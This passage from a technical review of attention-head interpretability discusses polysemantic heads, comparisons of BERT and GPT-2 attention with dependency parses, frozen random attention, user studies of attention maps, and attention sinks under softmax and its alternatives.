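The features reconstruct the vectors only approximately. The largest terms suggest which properties of the two tokens produced the match. A similar calculation for the value and output matrices shows what information the head moves.

In one poem, a head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" had not appeared before, so this cannot be ordinary induction. The feature pairs show that the head matches the sound at the end of the line and then copies the line break, as an induction head would. The heatmap shows the link but does not directly show that sound is the reason for it.

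Luger and colleagues found a clear case of an early-layer head with several functions. Previous research had found that it helps measure line width by attending from one line break to an earlier one. Across the full dataset, it also connects the pieces of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret", and the two pieces of a year, such as "776" to "1". These three behaviours formed separate clusters in the plots of queries, keys and outputs, and accounted for most of the examples the researchers saw.

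Another head's label was too narrow. Earlier work had studied how the head selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in the dataset were of this kind. It seems to help the model repeat relevant content from the context, including in dialogue and sentiment classification. Its vectors formed one continuous cloud, and features for different kinds of relevant content became similar after passing through its key matrix. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single general behaviour, but they checked only a handful of examples in this much detail.

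The hardest head to interpret from its examples suppresses attention between related entities. Its strongest tokens are mostly names of places, people and teams. In one passage it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Kidd, which might suggest that it links teams to their players. But it did not attend to him from "Nets", the team with which he is more closely associated. Luger and colleagues therefore wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

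The head's query and key matrices help explain this result. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17, after subtracting the mean vectors for countries and cities. After the head turns them into queries and keys, the average is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. The head therefore gives low scores to a country's own cities, which leaves more of the softmax weight for the others.

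On ordinary text the pattern is much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The median weight for 51 other African countries was 0.27. A reader who saw only the words would have no reason to connect "Ivory" with "a" and could easily dismiss the cell as noise. Luger and colleagues say they have explained only part of what this head does, even with places.

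Luger and colleagues want to break attention layers into simpler units that each do one thing, but see several theoretical obstacles. One is that a head can perform unrelated jobs and write the results in different directions, so later layers can tell them apart. A job may also be spread over several heads, in which case no single heatmap would show it. They suspect that this happens, but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

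Even a head with only one function may be hard to describe. Its scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, which can compare tokens along as many independent directions as a query has entries. Researchers have little experience interpreting such high-rank matrices. In earlier work published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers trained a layer of many simple heads to imitate an original attention layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the researchers could not solve the problems they had with training.

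Another difficulty is that softmax makes the weight on each token depend on the other tokens' scores. A head can follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B. Luger and colleagues studied one pair of tokens at a time, so they could not detect such rules and don't know how common they are. One example is the induction head that falls back on the first token.

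### Different quantities in the same kind of picture

Some pictures that resemble attention heatmaps show something other than attention weights. Grad-CAM, a method developed for image networks built from convolutional layers, is a common source of them. Each channel $A^k$ of a convolutional layer records how strongly some visual pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a class, such as "dog", would change with each channel. It averages these gradients over the image to get an importance $w_k$, and draws

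$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k A^k\right),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Vision Transformers process image patches as tokens and have no single equivalent of the convolutional channels that Grad-CAM uses. Researchers can apply the method to token vectors, attention weights, attention head outputs or other quantities, and display any of the results as a heatmap over the image. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a related method on vision Transformers. Only 26 justified the adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that did, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. The sample came from selected publishers, so these proportions may not hold for the whole literature.

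The choice of heatmap can completely change what a model appears to attend to. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible maps for a single standard model. They drew many of them for one photograph of a dog that the model had classified correctly. Some highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and some from the last layer were nearly blank. With so many maps to choose from, researchers may pick the one that looks most convincing, even without meaning to.

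The term "attention map" is also ambiguous in research on text. In *Explaining Explanations*, Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues (2026) trained CamemBERT, a French language model, to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces, then used discourse analysis to interpret its attention maps for 1,000 articles. Reported speech and references to time stood out in news, while expressive punctuation, evaluative adjectives and first-person pronouns stood out in opinion pieces.

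These maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's output back through its layers and assigns part of it to each input token. The maps therefore estimate which words contributed to the classification, but they do not show that any head gave those words high attention weights. The linguistic analysis can still help interpret the highlighted words, for example by explaining why a punctuation mark might indicate an opinion piece.

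### Whether attention maps help people predict a model

If attention maps explain a model's behaviour to ordinary users, they should help those users predict it. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu et al., 2018) tested this with 280 online workers and 28,000 responses. The workers saw images with a question and predicted either whether a model would answer correctly or exactly what it would say. Each completed 50 practice and 50 test examples. The model predated the Transformer but had attention over both the image and the question.

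Feedback during practice raised accuracy at predicting the exact answer from 21.27% to 51.11%, and raised accuracy at predicting success or failure by about 13 percentage points from 62.66%. Attention maps made no statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. While piloting the tasks, Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that it was easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

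Ray and colleagues found much the same for a Transformer. People's predictions of whether the model would answer correctly were 57.18% accurate without a map and 56.87% accurate with one averaged over all heads in the last layer. People tended to expect a right answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the image, but the correlations above show that the maps highlighted it almost as well when the model was wrong.

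A second map, showing where the model was likely to make errors, raised accuracy to about 60%. Ray and colleagues had also replaced the averaged attention map in those trials but did not test the new attention maps on people separately, so the gain cannot be credited to better attention maps alone.

A small experiment with text showed no clear benefit either. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), 30 workers in three groups studied 40 film reviews with a BERT classifier's predictions and highlighted words. They then guessed its predictions for 20 new reviews without highlights. Workers who had seen highlights based on attention guessed correctly 69% of the time on average, compared with 75% for those who had seen random highlights. The difference was not statistically significant, and the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

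Neural networks did learn from the same kind of information. With 8,000 training examples, a student network without an attention mechanism matched the classifier's predictions 88.3% of the time when trained with attention-based highlights, compared with 86.4% with random highlights and 85.1% with none. The attention weights therefore contained some information about the classifier's behaviour, even though people did not measurably benefit from it. *ALMANACS* (2023), an automated test of explanations, found that verbal descriptions of two language models' final-layer attention did not improve predictions of the models' behaviour. This may be partly because turning the weights into words loses information.

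In most of these experiments, non-specialists saw general-purpose maps and were asked about a model's answers rather than the function of a particular head. The results are good evidence against using such maps as explanations for ordinary users, but weaker evidence about whether a researcher can learn something by studying one head across many texts.

### From a heatmap to a testable hypothesis

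A heatmap can support a hypothesis about an attention head, but the hypothesis still needs testing by other means. It has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be wrong. Luger and colleagues could test the suppression head because they could predict which city it should attend to in a new sentence. They had no description of the answer-selection head precise enough to check against every example, so they could not validate their account of it in the same way.

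Researchers can test whether a head detects a relation by checking its attention on new sentences. To test whether the model uses that relation, they need interventions such as ablation. *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models* (Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues, 2026), a review of 191 studies, classifies such interventions as functional methods.

Even a correct hypothesis may need refinement. The heatmaps and feature pairs for the line-width head suggested that it connects the two pieces of any year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues put each year into the same sentence in turn, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

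## Comparisons with parsed sentences and untrained networks

Researchers can test whether an attention head detects a grammatical relation by comparing its attention with the known grammar of sentences. Most of these comparisons use dependency parses. A dependency parse links every word except the root to one other word, its parent, and labels each link with a relation such as subject or object. (Linguists also call the parent the "head", which is unrelated to attention heads.) In "Both old dogs bark", the parent of "Both" and "old" is "dogs", and the parent of "dogs" is the root, "bark".

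Dependency parsing means finding these links automatically. The usual measure is the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words for which a parser picks the right parent, ignoring the label on the link. A simple baseline called right-branching always picks the next word as the parent. In the example, it is right about "old" and "dogs" but wrong about "Both", so it finds two of the three parents without using any grammar.

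### Scoring a head's strongest weight

The standard method turns each row of attention weights into one guess. For each word, researchers find the other word with the largest weight and count a hit if the parse links the two. If $E_r$ is the set of word pairs $(i, j)$ that have relation $r$ in the parsed text, a head's accuracy on $r$ is

$$\text{accuracy}_r = \frac{\left|\{(i,j) \in E_r : j = \arg\max_m \alpha_{im}\}\right|}{|E_r|}.$$

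The attending word $i$ can be either the parent or the dependent, and researchers usually try both. Under a causal mask, only the later word in a pair can attend to the earlier one.

This method avoids much of the distortion softmax causes because temperature does not change which weight is largest. The toy row for "bark" scores one hit at any temperature.

Attention sinks are still a problem, since they would have the largest weight in many rows. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a model that reads a whole text at once and learns by filling in hidden words. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of its attention went to the marker that separates passages. They therefore ignored this marker and the one that opens the text, though they say this made little difference for most heads. As in a heatmap redrawn without its sink, the strongest remaining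 word may have only a tiny weight, yet it counts as a full hit.

### Specialist heads and the positional baseline

Clark and colleagues scored all 144 heads of the smaller English BERT on newspaper sentences with dependency labels. The best single head reached a UAS of 34.5 over all relations, compared with 26.3 for right-branching. Some heads did far better on individual relations. The baseline in the table below always guesses the word at the fixed distance that works best for each relation. The first number in each head's name is its layer.

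| Relation | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed-distance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and particle ("give up") | 6-7 | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun and determiner ("the dog") | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and direct object | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun and adjective | 4-10 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun and modifying noun | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Verb and subject | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |

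The particle head has the highest accuracy but is only 7.7 percentage points above the baseline, because a particle usually comes right after its verb. The object head is nearly 47 points above the baseline. Head 4-10 finds the parent of a modifying noun 70% of the time, but guessing the next word works equally well.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, came across an even clearer case in GPT-2 Small. They measured the share of a head's total attention that connects words with a dependency between them:

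$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, d_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is 1 if the parse links words $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They left out attention to the first token, which took up 57% of the total on average.

The head that aligned best with grammar, at 0.42, simply attended to the previous token, although heads that attend by position had been expected to align poorly. Its pattern hardly changed from one sentence to the next, with a variability of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the same sentences, 42% of words have a dependency with the word before them, so any head that always attends to the previous word will score about 0.42. Without the variability measure, this head would have appeared to track grammar better than any other head in the model.

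In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) called a head syntactic only if its accuracy on a relation was at least 10% higher than a baseline of always guessing the most common distance between the two words. They applied this rule to translation-model encoders with 48 heads each, using sentences labelled by an automatic parser. In an English–Russian model, one head attended from verbs to their objects with 78% accuracy, compared with 41% for the baseline. The best head for attending from nouns to their adjectives did not qualify, because its accuracy was 74% and the baseline was 72%. The 10% margin is a convention rather than a statistical test, but it excludes heads that do little more than attend to a word a fixed distance away.

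The results also depended on the training text. The head that best attended from verbs to their subjects was 45% accurate in a model trained on standard translation data and 77% accurate in one trained on film subtitles. The baselines were 35% and 45%, so the lead over the baseline grew from 10 to 32 points. Voita and colleagues suggest that the lead was larger for subtitles because they contain many more first- and second-person subjects. About 91% of subjects in the standard data were third person, compared with 47% in the subtitles. Russian verbs change their form with the person of the subject, so tracking person is more useful for translating subtitles. They did not test this explanation, but the difference between two models with the same architecture is hard to attribute to softmax.

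### No head that parses whole sentences

*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with the larger BERT, which has 384 heads, and added an untrained copy with random parameters. It counted links in either direction. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each relation.

| Relation | Trained BERT | Fixed-distance baseline | Untrained BERT |
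|---|---|---|---|
| Noun and determiner | 96.3% | 56.7% | 12.6% |
| Verb and object | 86.4% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Noun and adjective | 84.0% | 78.7% | 11.1% |
| Verb and subject | 60.7% | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| Verb and adverbial clause | 26.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% |

The match between BERT's heads and the parses must come from training. Picking the best of several hundred heads for each relation favours heads that do well by luck, but the best heads in the untrained copy, picked from just as many, did worse than the fixed-distance guess on most relations.

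Htut and colleagues also looked for a generalist, a single head whose weights would give the parse of a whole sentence. They treated each attention matrix as a network of weighted links and extracted the tree with the largest total weight. The best trees were only slightly better than the right-branching baseline, even though they were given the correct root and the baseline was not. Htut and colleagues concluded that BERT has specialist heads for particular relations but no generalist. The review *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) treats the existence of specialists as well established. The margins over both baselines support this for determiners and objects.

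Combining heads gives information about whole sentences. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict each word's parent from the weights of all 144 heads in both directions, and it reached a UAS of 61. When the classifier also used word vectors to set how much each head counted, it reached 77. A classifier trained on parses can learn some grammar by itself, so they ran two controls. A classifier given the word vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention weights, reached 58. Another, given attention weights from a BERT with its original word and position vectors but otherwise random parameters, reached 30. The trained attention weights therefore contain considerable grammatical information that distance and word identity do not supply, though no single heatmap shows it.

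*Universal Dependencies According to BERT* (Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček, 2020) found that single heads match parses poorly partly because several heads share one relation. For example, one head links adjectives to nouns up to two positions away, and another handles longer distances. Trees built from one head per relation and direction had a UAS of 37.4, barely above the right-branching baseline of 35.5, whereas averaging up to four heads for each gave 52.0. The heads were chosen on separate sentences, so this gain does not come from selecting them on the test data.

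The second reason is that BERT's attention patterns follow different grammatical conventions from the annotators'. In "cat is an animal", the annotation makes "animal" the root, while BERT's attention fits a parse with "is" as the root. The annotation links every item in a list to the first item, but BERT's heads link each one to the item before it. When Limisiewicz and colleagues changed the annotation to match these patterns, the accuracy of attention from verbs to subjects rose from 70.1% to 76.0%. Some disagreements with a parse are therefore differences of convention rather than errors. Changing the annotation to match the model also makes agreement easier to achieve, so they were right to use the original annotation when scoring the trees.

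The method worked less well in languages that put the verb last. Trees from a multilingual BERT had a UAS of 28.8 in Korean and 29.3 in Turkish, while the simple branching baseline scored 49.3 and 38.8. Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that the model had been trained on too little text in these languages.

A better model does not necessarily have heads that match parses more closely. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained longer on more text, and it outperforms BERT on many language tasks. Yet Htut and colleagues found that RoBERTa's best head for objects reached only 69.3% and its best head for determiners 74.4%, both about 20 points below BERT's. Either RoBERTa spreads these relations over more heads or it represents them elsewhere.

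### Whether the model needs its specialist heads

Voita and colleagues went beyond correlation by removing heads. They gave each encoder head a gate that could shut off its output, then continued training with a penalty for every open gate. On the standard English–Russian data, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered performance by only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. On subtitles, the model lost 0.25 points with four encoder heads left.

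Heads with an identifiable role were removed last. With 17 heads left, the encoder still had heads for every role the researchers had identified, including the syntactic ones. This is good evidence that tracking syntactic relations helps translation, and that a typical encoder head matters little, whatever its heatmap looks like.

The pruning result is weaker evidence about what each original head was doing, because the encoder kept learning while it lost heads. Some heads that had attended by position started to track dependencies as well. The pruned models also did better than models trained from scratch with the same few heads, so the extra heads may have been useful during training even if the finished translator could do without them. Ablating heads in a finished model without further training tests their role more directly.

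### Networks with attention that nobody trained

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that every interpretability method should be tested on randomised networks. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon, and the standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs. A similar problem affects the sparse autoencoders described earlier. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic ratings of how well a description fits a feature were similar for trained and randomised models.

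The parse comparisons pass this test, since untrained BERT does badly on them. Another control is to freeze the attention matrices at random values and train other parts of the model. If readable patterns still appear, training those matrices cannot have produced them.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze every layer of a Transformer at its random starting values. They trained only the input vectors for tokens and positions and the final step that converts the output into predictions. In one task, the input listed up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, such as "a 1 b 2 c 3", then repeated one marker, and the network had to output its value. A two-layer random network with vectors of 1,024 numbers solved this perfectly. Its heatmaps looked like those of an induction head. In the first layer, each value attended to its marker, and in the second,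 the repeated marker attended to the right value.

This is possible because attention scores depend on the token vectors as well as on the query and key matrices. Even if the matrices are random and fixed, training can change the vectors until the right pairs have high scores. A large random matrix has many directions, and Zhong and Andreas show that training moves the computation into a small set of them where the random network already does something useful. With vectors of only 16 numbers, the random network's accuracy on the task was 7.5%, though a fully trained network of that size reached only 12%.

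Their random networks were much worse at language. On simple children's stories, a random network with vectors of 512 numbers had a prediction loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained network with vectors of 32. The best fully trained networks reached 1.35.

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze the query and key matrices and trained everything else. For comparison, they trained a model in which a fixed random matrix replaced the attention weights, so each token drew on the others in the same proportions regardless of the text. They tested both models on a similar retrieval task and on two collections of text.

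| Model | Retrieval accuracy | Log perplexity, Wikipedia | Log perplexity, educational web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Frozen random query and key matrices | 97.0% | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| Fixed random weights | 11.2% | 3.73 | 4.08 |

Dong and colleagues describe the model with frozen matrices as competitive at language modelling, though its perplexity was about 12% higher than the fully trained model's on web pages and 34% higher on Wikipedia. Training the matrices therefore helps, but the model formed induction heads even with them frozen. The model with fixed attention weights could not form induction heads, because its weights did not depend on the input.

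An earlier study, *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021), froze the attention layers of a GPT-2 model pretrained on language, then trained the input and output layers and a few other parameters on unrelated tasks. In one task, the model had to compare two five-bit strings and report where they differed. A heatmap of the first layer's attention showed a diagonal pattern, with the output attending to exactly the two bits it had to compare. A model with random frozen layers solved the task equally well and had the same pattern, but fainter and with more weight elsewhere. On tasks such as classifying images, Lu and colleagues found no easily interpretable patterns, even though the frozen GPT-2 did about as well as fully trained networks.

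A readable pattern is thus evidence that training shaped the model's behaviour, but not that it shaped the query and key matrices of the head where the pattern appears. When a BERT head attends from objects to their verbs, the head's own matrices may have learned to recognise objects, or earlier layers may have learned to produce vectors that the head happens to match. The dependency is learned in either case, but the head itself may not have learned it, and studying only the head's matrices could miss most of the explanation. The frozen networks that produced readable patterns did so on retrieval and bit strings, so we don't yet know how well frozen random heads would match a parse.

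### Whether a position still stands for its word

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, report a failed attempt to use attention to study abstraction, for example whether a head links "Labradoodle" to "dog". Following common practice, they collected the attention weights from every layer and head, drew them as heatmaps and arcs, and compared the strongest links with the relations they expected.

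Abdelhalim and colleagues then tested whether the vector at each position still represents the input word at that position. By the middle layers, the vectors had become much less similar to the original word vectors. In another test, they shuffled the word vectors, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, and the resulting attention maps still looked linguistically structured. They concluded that attention maps cannot be treated as stable relations between words.

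The second test is a strong argument against judging maps by eye. If a map looks grammatical even after the words are shuffled, looking grammatical is not evidence of anything. The argument does not apply to the parse comparisons, which count matches with a reference parse. Abdelhalim and colleagues did not score their altered maps against parses, and they give no figures for how structured the maps looked or how far the similarity fell.

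A word's identity can survive the loss of similarity. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated how much each input token contributes to each later vector. After one layer, the median contribution of a position's own token was only 30.6%, but that token was always the largest contributor in the first three layers and was still the largest at 70% of positions in the last two. The original token could often be identified even where another contributed more.

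*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in models with a causal mask, different inputs almost always produce different internal vectors. It uses this to reconstruct the exact input by trying every possible token in turn until one produces a matching vector. This shows that the information is still present, but not that a head can easily use it. However, *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found that from about the eighth layer on, vectors were hard to interpret in terms of the original words. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) reports that how much information about token identity a model discards also depends on its training task.

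BERT's specialist heads are evidence that the vector at each position keeps some connection to its word. The heads for determiners, objects and objects of prepositions are in layers 8 and 9 of 12, and they could not pick out the right word so often if that connection had been lost entirely by then. The failure that Abdelhalim and colleagues describe is therefore a good reason to distrust individual links in deep layers, such as the link from "Ivory" to "a" in the Zambia passage, but it does not discredit matches that hold across thousands of sentences.

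### What a match with a parse leaves open

Accuracy on a relation covers only the words that have that relation. A head that attends from every noun to the nearest verb will score well on objects, but it will also attend to verbs from nouns that are not objects, and the formula above doesn't count those cases. To show that a head detects objects in particular, researchers also need to know what it does on other words. Clark and colleagues offer some evidence of this for their object head, which mostly attends to the separator marker from words that are not nouns.

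The fixed-distance baseline is also quite weak. A head could beat it without representing grammatical structure, by using a rule that combines distance with word type, such as "the nearest noun to the right". Testing the head on sentences in which the nearest noun is the wrong one would distinguish such a rule from a representation of grammatical structure.

A match between attention and a parsed relation also doesn't show that the model uses the relation where one would expect. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) looked for the units in language models that respond most to grammar. For agreement, such as between subject and verb, most of these units were in the feedforward layers, which process each token separately. Units in the attention layers were more prominent for relations that tend to span longer distances. A head that reliably attends from verbs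 to their subjects may therefore contribute little to choosing between "bark" and "barks", or it may supply information that the feedforward layers then use.

Researchers still use attention between grammatically related words as evidence of syntactic ability. *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) adds information from parses to a model's position encoding and tests whether the model can tell which verbs take an object. In 17 of 20 examples that the modified model got right and the original got wrong, the modified model had more attention from the verb to the object, averaged over all heads. Chance alone would rarely produce this result. But the modified model succeeded in all 20 examples, so they cannot show whether the extra attention is absent when it fails, or whether the extra attention contributed to the right answers.

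## Experiments that replace softmax

To test whether an attention pattern depends on softmax, researchers can train two models on the same text, one with softmax and one with a different way of turning scores into weights, and see which parts of the pattern disappear without softmax. This is more direct than a parse comparison, which can show that training produced a pattern but not whether the model would have learned it without softmax. So far, researchers have trained such pairs mainly to study attention sinks.

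### How to count attention sinks

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, by Gu, Pang and colleagues, introduced the usual measure. For a text of $T$ tokens, they average the first column of each head's attention matrix. The sink rate is the share of heads for which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\bar\alpha^{(h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha^{(h)}_{i1}, \qquad \text{sink rate} = \frac{\text{number of heads with } \bar\alpha^{(h)} > \epsilon}{\text{number of heads}}.$$

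Gu and colleagues use a threshold of $\epsilon = 0.3$ and say there is no principled way to choose it. The length of the text also has to be fixed, because it affects which heads count as having a sink. In the earlier table, the first column of a head with equal scores averaged 0.34 over eight tokens, so that head would count as having a sink. Over 64 tokens, the length they used, the same head averages only 0.07.

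By this measure, 99.0% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77.0% of those in GPT-2 XL have a sink on ordinary text. On random tokens the rates are still 91.2% and 70.3%, so sinks do not depend on the text making sense. But when the input is one token repeated 64 times, LLaMA3-8B's rate drops to zero, while GPT-2 XL's is 62.3%. LLaMA3 encodes only relative positions, and Gu and colleagues prove that in such models the repeated tokens all have identical vectors, so attention is spread across them. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, so its first token remains distinguishable.

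### Training with and without normalization

To find out when sinks appear, Gu and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models, with about 60 million parameters not counting token embeddings, on 5 billion tokens. Sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and became more common as training continued, reaching a rate of 18.2% by the end. When they trained for the same number of steps on much less text, the sinks disappeared.

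The training data also affected where the sink formed. When the first two tokens of every training sequence were random, the sink moved to the second token. When the same token always appeared in the second or third position, the sink moved there. The causal mask affects the sink's position too. When Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, let the first ten tokens of each text attend to one another freely, the sink formed on the fifth token.

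Gu and colleagues then replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, in which each weight is $\sigma(s_{ij}) = 1/(1+e^{-s_{ij}})$. They trained one model with these weights and another with the weights divided by their sum, as softmax does with its exponentials. They also trained a model with "ELU plus one", a function that equals the exponential for negative scores and $s_{ij}+1$ for positive ones.

| Function of the score | Divided by the row's sum | Sink rate | Validation loss |
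|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.8% | 3.69 |

For the unnormalized models, Gu and colleagues rescaled each row of attention weights to sum to one when measuring the sink rate, but not during training. Without this step, they could have missed a sink because all the weights were small.

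The two sigmoid models give the clearest comparison because they differ only in normalization. Removing it lowered the sink rate from 30.2% to 0.4% without increasing the loss, so sinks depend on the normalization rather than on the exponential. The result held in models with a billion parameters, where the sink rate was 45.1% with softmax and 2.5% with unnormalized sigmoid attention, although the sigmoid model's loss was slightly higher (3.10 compared with 3.07).

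Another experiment kept softmax but gave each head an extra key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. The sink moved to this key in 73.3% of heads, and no head had a sink on the first token. When the researchers gave the extra key a large value vector instead, the sink returned to the first token. This fits the no-op explanation of sinks.

Different models produce sinks through different mechanisms. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the mechanism in the smallest GPT-2. The first layer's feedforward network turns the first position's vector into one with a few very large entries. In later layers, a learned constant in the queries gives a high score to keys with those entries, regardless of which token is attending. Tokens in the second half of a 40-token text gave the first token an average weight of 0.563.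 Setting the query constants to zero lowered this weight to 0.251, and giving the first token the position vector of the second lowered it to 0.017. Blanking the first token's word vector left the weight almost unchanged, at 0.561.

Many models with strong sinks have no such query constants, and Gu and colleagues found sinks even in a model with no position encoding. So none of the parts that Ran-Milo and colleagues identified can be the general cause of sinks. The pressure to form a sink seems to come from the normalization, and training builds one from the parts available.

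### A task that softmax cannot solve without a sink

These experiments show that models with softmax form sinks, but not that they must. Ran-Milo proves that they must form sinks for the trigger task described earlier.

Each token's vector has one coordinate that marks the first token, one that marks the trigger and one that marks every other token. The remaining coordinates hold random content, except in the first token, where they are zero. If the trigger is at position $j$, the correct output is

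$$y_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k & \text{if } i = j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The average includes the trigger but leaves out the first token. Ran-Milo defines a model's loss as its largest error at any position on any possible input, so a model with a small average error can still have a large loss.

The first theorem is a precise version of the result for one-layer softmax models. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if the loss is low enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the first token's weight is at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every position except the trigger. The second theorem, which covers models with several layers, is weaker because it guarantees a weight this high only in at least one layer and at least one position other than the first token and the trigger. The third theorem is the ReLU result described earlier.

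A three-token input is enough to show why the first theorem holds. Let it consist of the first token $b$, an ordinary token $z$ and the trigger $t$, and let $V$ be the matrix that turns a token's vector into its contribution to the output.

At position 1, the first token can attend only to itself, and the correct output is zero. So $Vb$ must be close to zero.

At position 2, the output $\alpha_{21}Vb + \alpha_{22}Vz$ must also be close to zero. The first term is small, so $\alpha_{22}Vz$ must be small too. Either the first token gets nearly all the weight, leaving little for $z$, or $Vz$ is close to zero.

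Now suppose that the weight on $z$ is not small, so that $Vz$ has to be close to zero. At the trigger, the output is

$$\alpha_{31}Vb + \alpha_{32}Vz + \alpha_{33}Vt.$$

Only the last term can be large, and it always points in the direction of $Vt$. The correct output is $(z+t)/2$, which depends on $z$. If another ordinary token $z'$ with the same property replaces $z$, the correct output changes by $(z'-z)/2$, but the model's output can change only along $Vt$. Ran-Milo shows that if the model avoids the sink often enough, there must be two such tokens whose difference points in another direction. The model then gets at least one of the two inputs wrong, which contradicts the low loss.

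The same argument works for longer inputs because adding a token to a softmax row can only lower the weights of the existing tokens. Ran-Milo notes that the argument applies to any attention mechanism that has this property and whose rows sum to at least some fixed positive number. Normalized sigmoid attention meets both conditions, which is consistent with the high sink rate Gu and colleagues measured for it.

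ReLU attention escapes the argument because its rows can sum to zero. After the first position, its weights are

$$\alpha_{ik} = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(s_{ik})}{i-1}.$$

The query and key matrices can be set so that the score is 1 when the trigger attends to any token except the first, and 0 otherwise. At the trigger, each of the $j-1$ tokens then has a weight of $1/(j-1)$, which gives the correct average. Everywhere else the weights and the output are zero.

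Ran-Milo also trained models on inputs of 16 tokens. The one-layer softmax model put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position, with almost no variation over 1,000 test inputs. The ReLU model was about as accurate and gave the first token almost no weight. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, some heads had strong sinks, but at least one gave the first token almost no weight at any later position. No head formed a sink in the ReLU models.

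The first token is an ideal sink in this task because it has no content and the average leaves it out, whereas every ordinary token needs a value vector that preserves its content. A head in a language model may need to copy only some kinds of token, and could use any of the others, such as full stops, for a no-op. The theorem shows that a sink can be part of a correct solution rather than a failure of training, but not how many heads in a language model perform tasks like this one. Ran-Milo concludes that penalizing attention to the first token may only make the sink form elsewhere, which is plausible given how easily changes in the training data moved it.

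### Other ways for a head to do nothing

Several modifications let a head output almost nothing without a sink. The simplest adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{1 + \sum_k \exp(s_k)}.$$

This is the same as adding a token whose score is always 0 and whose value vector is zero. In the toy row for "bark", the exponentials sum to 26.5, so the weights now total 26.5/27.5, or 0.96. If all four scores are −10, the weights total about 0.0002 and the head adds almost nothing. Adding a constant to every score, which has no effect under softmax, now changes the weights.

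Kaul and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models that differed only in whether 1 was added to the softmax denominator. The first token received 46% of all attention with standard softmax and 4% with the added 1. They found that the change did not affect training stability or performance.

A second version replaces the 1 with $e^b$, where $b$ is a number that each head learns. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a learned term of this kind, as Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) note in *Softpick*. If $Z = \sum_k \exp(s_k)$, then

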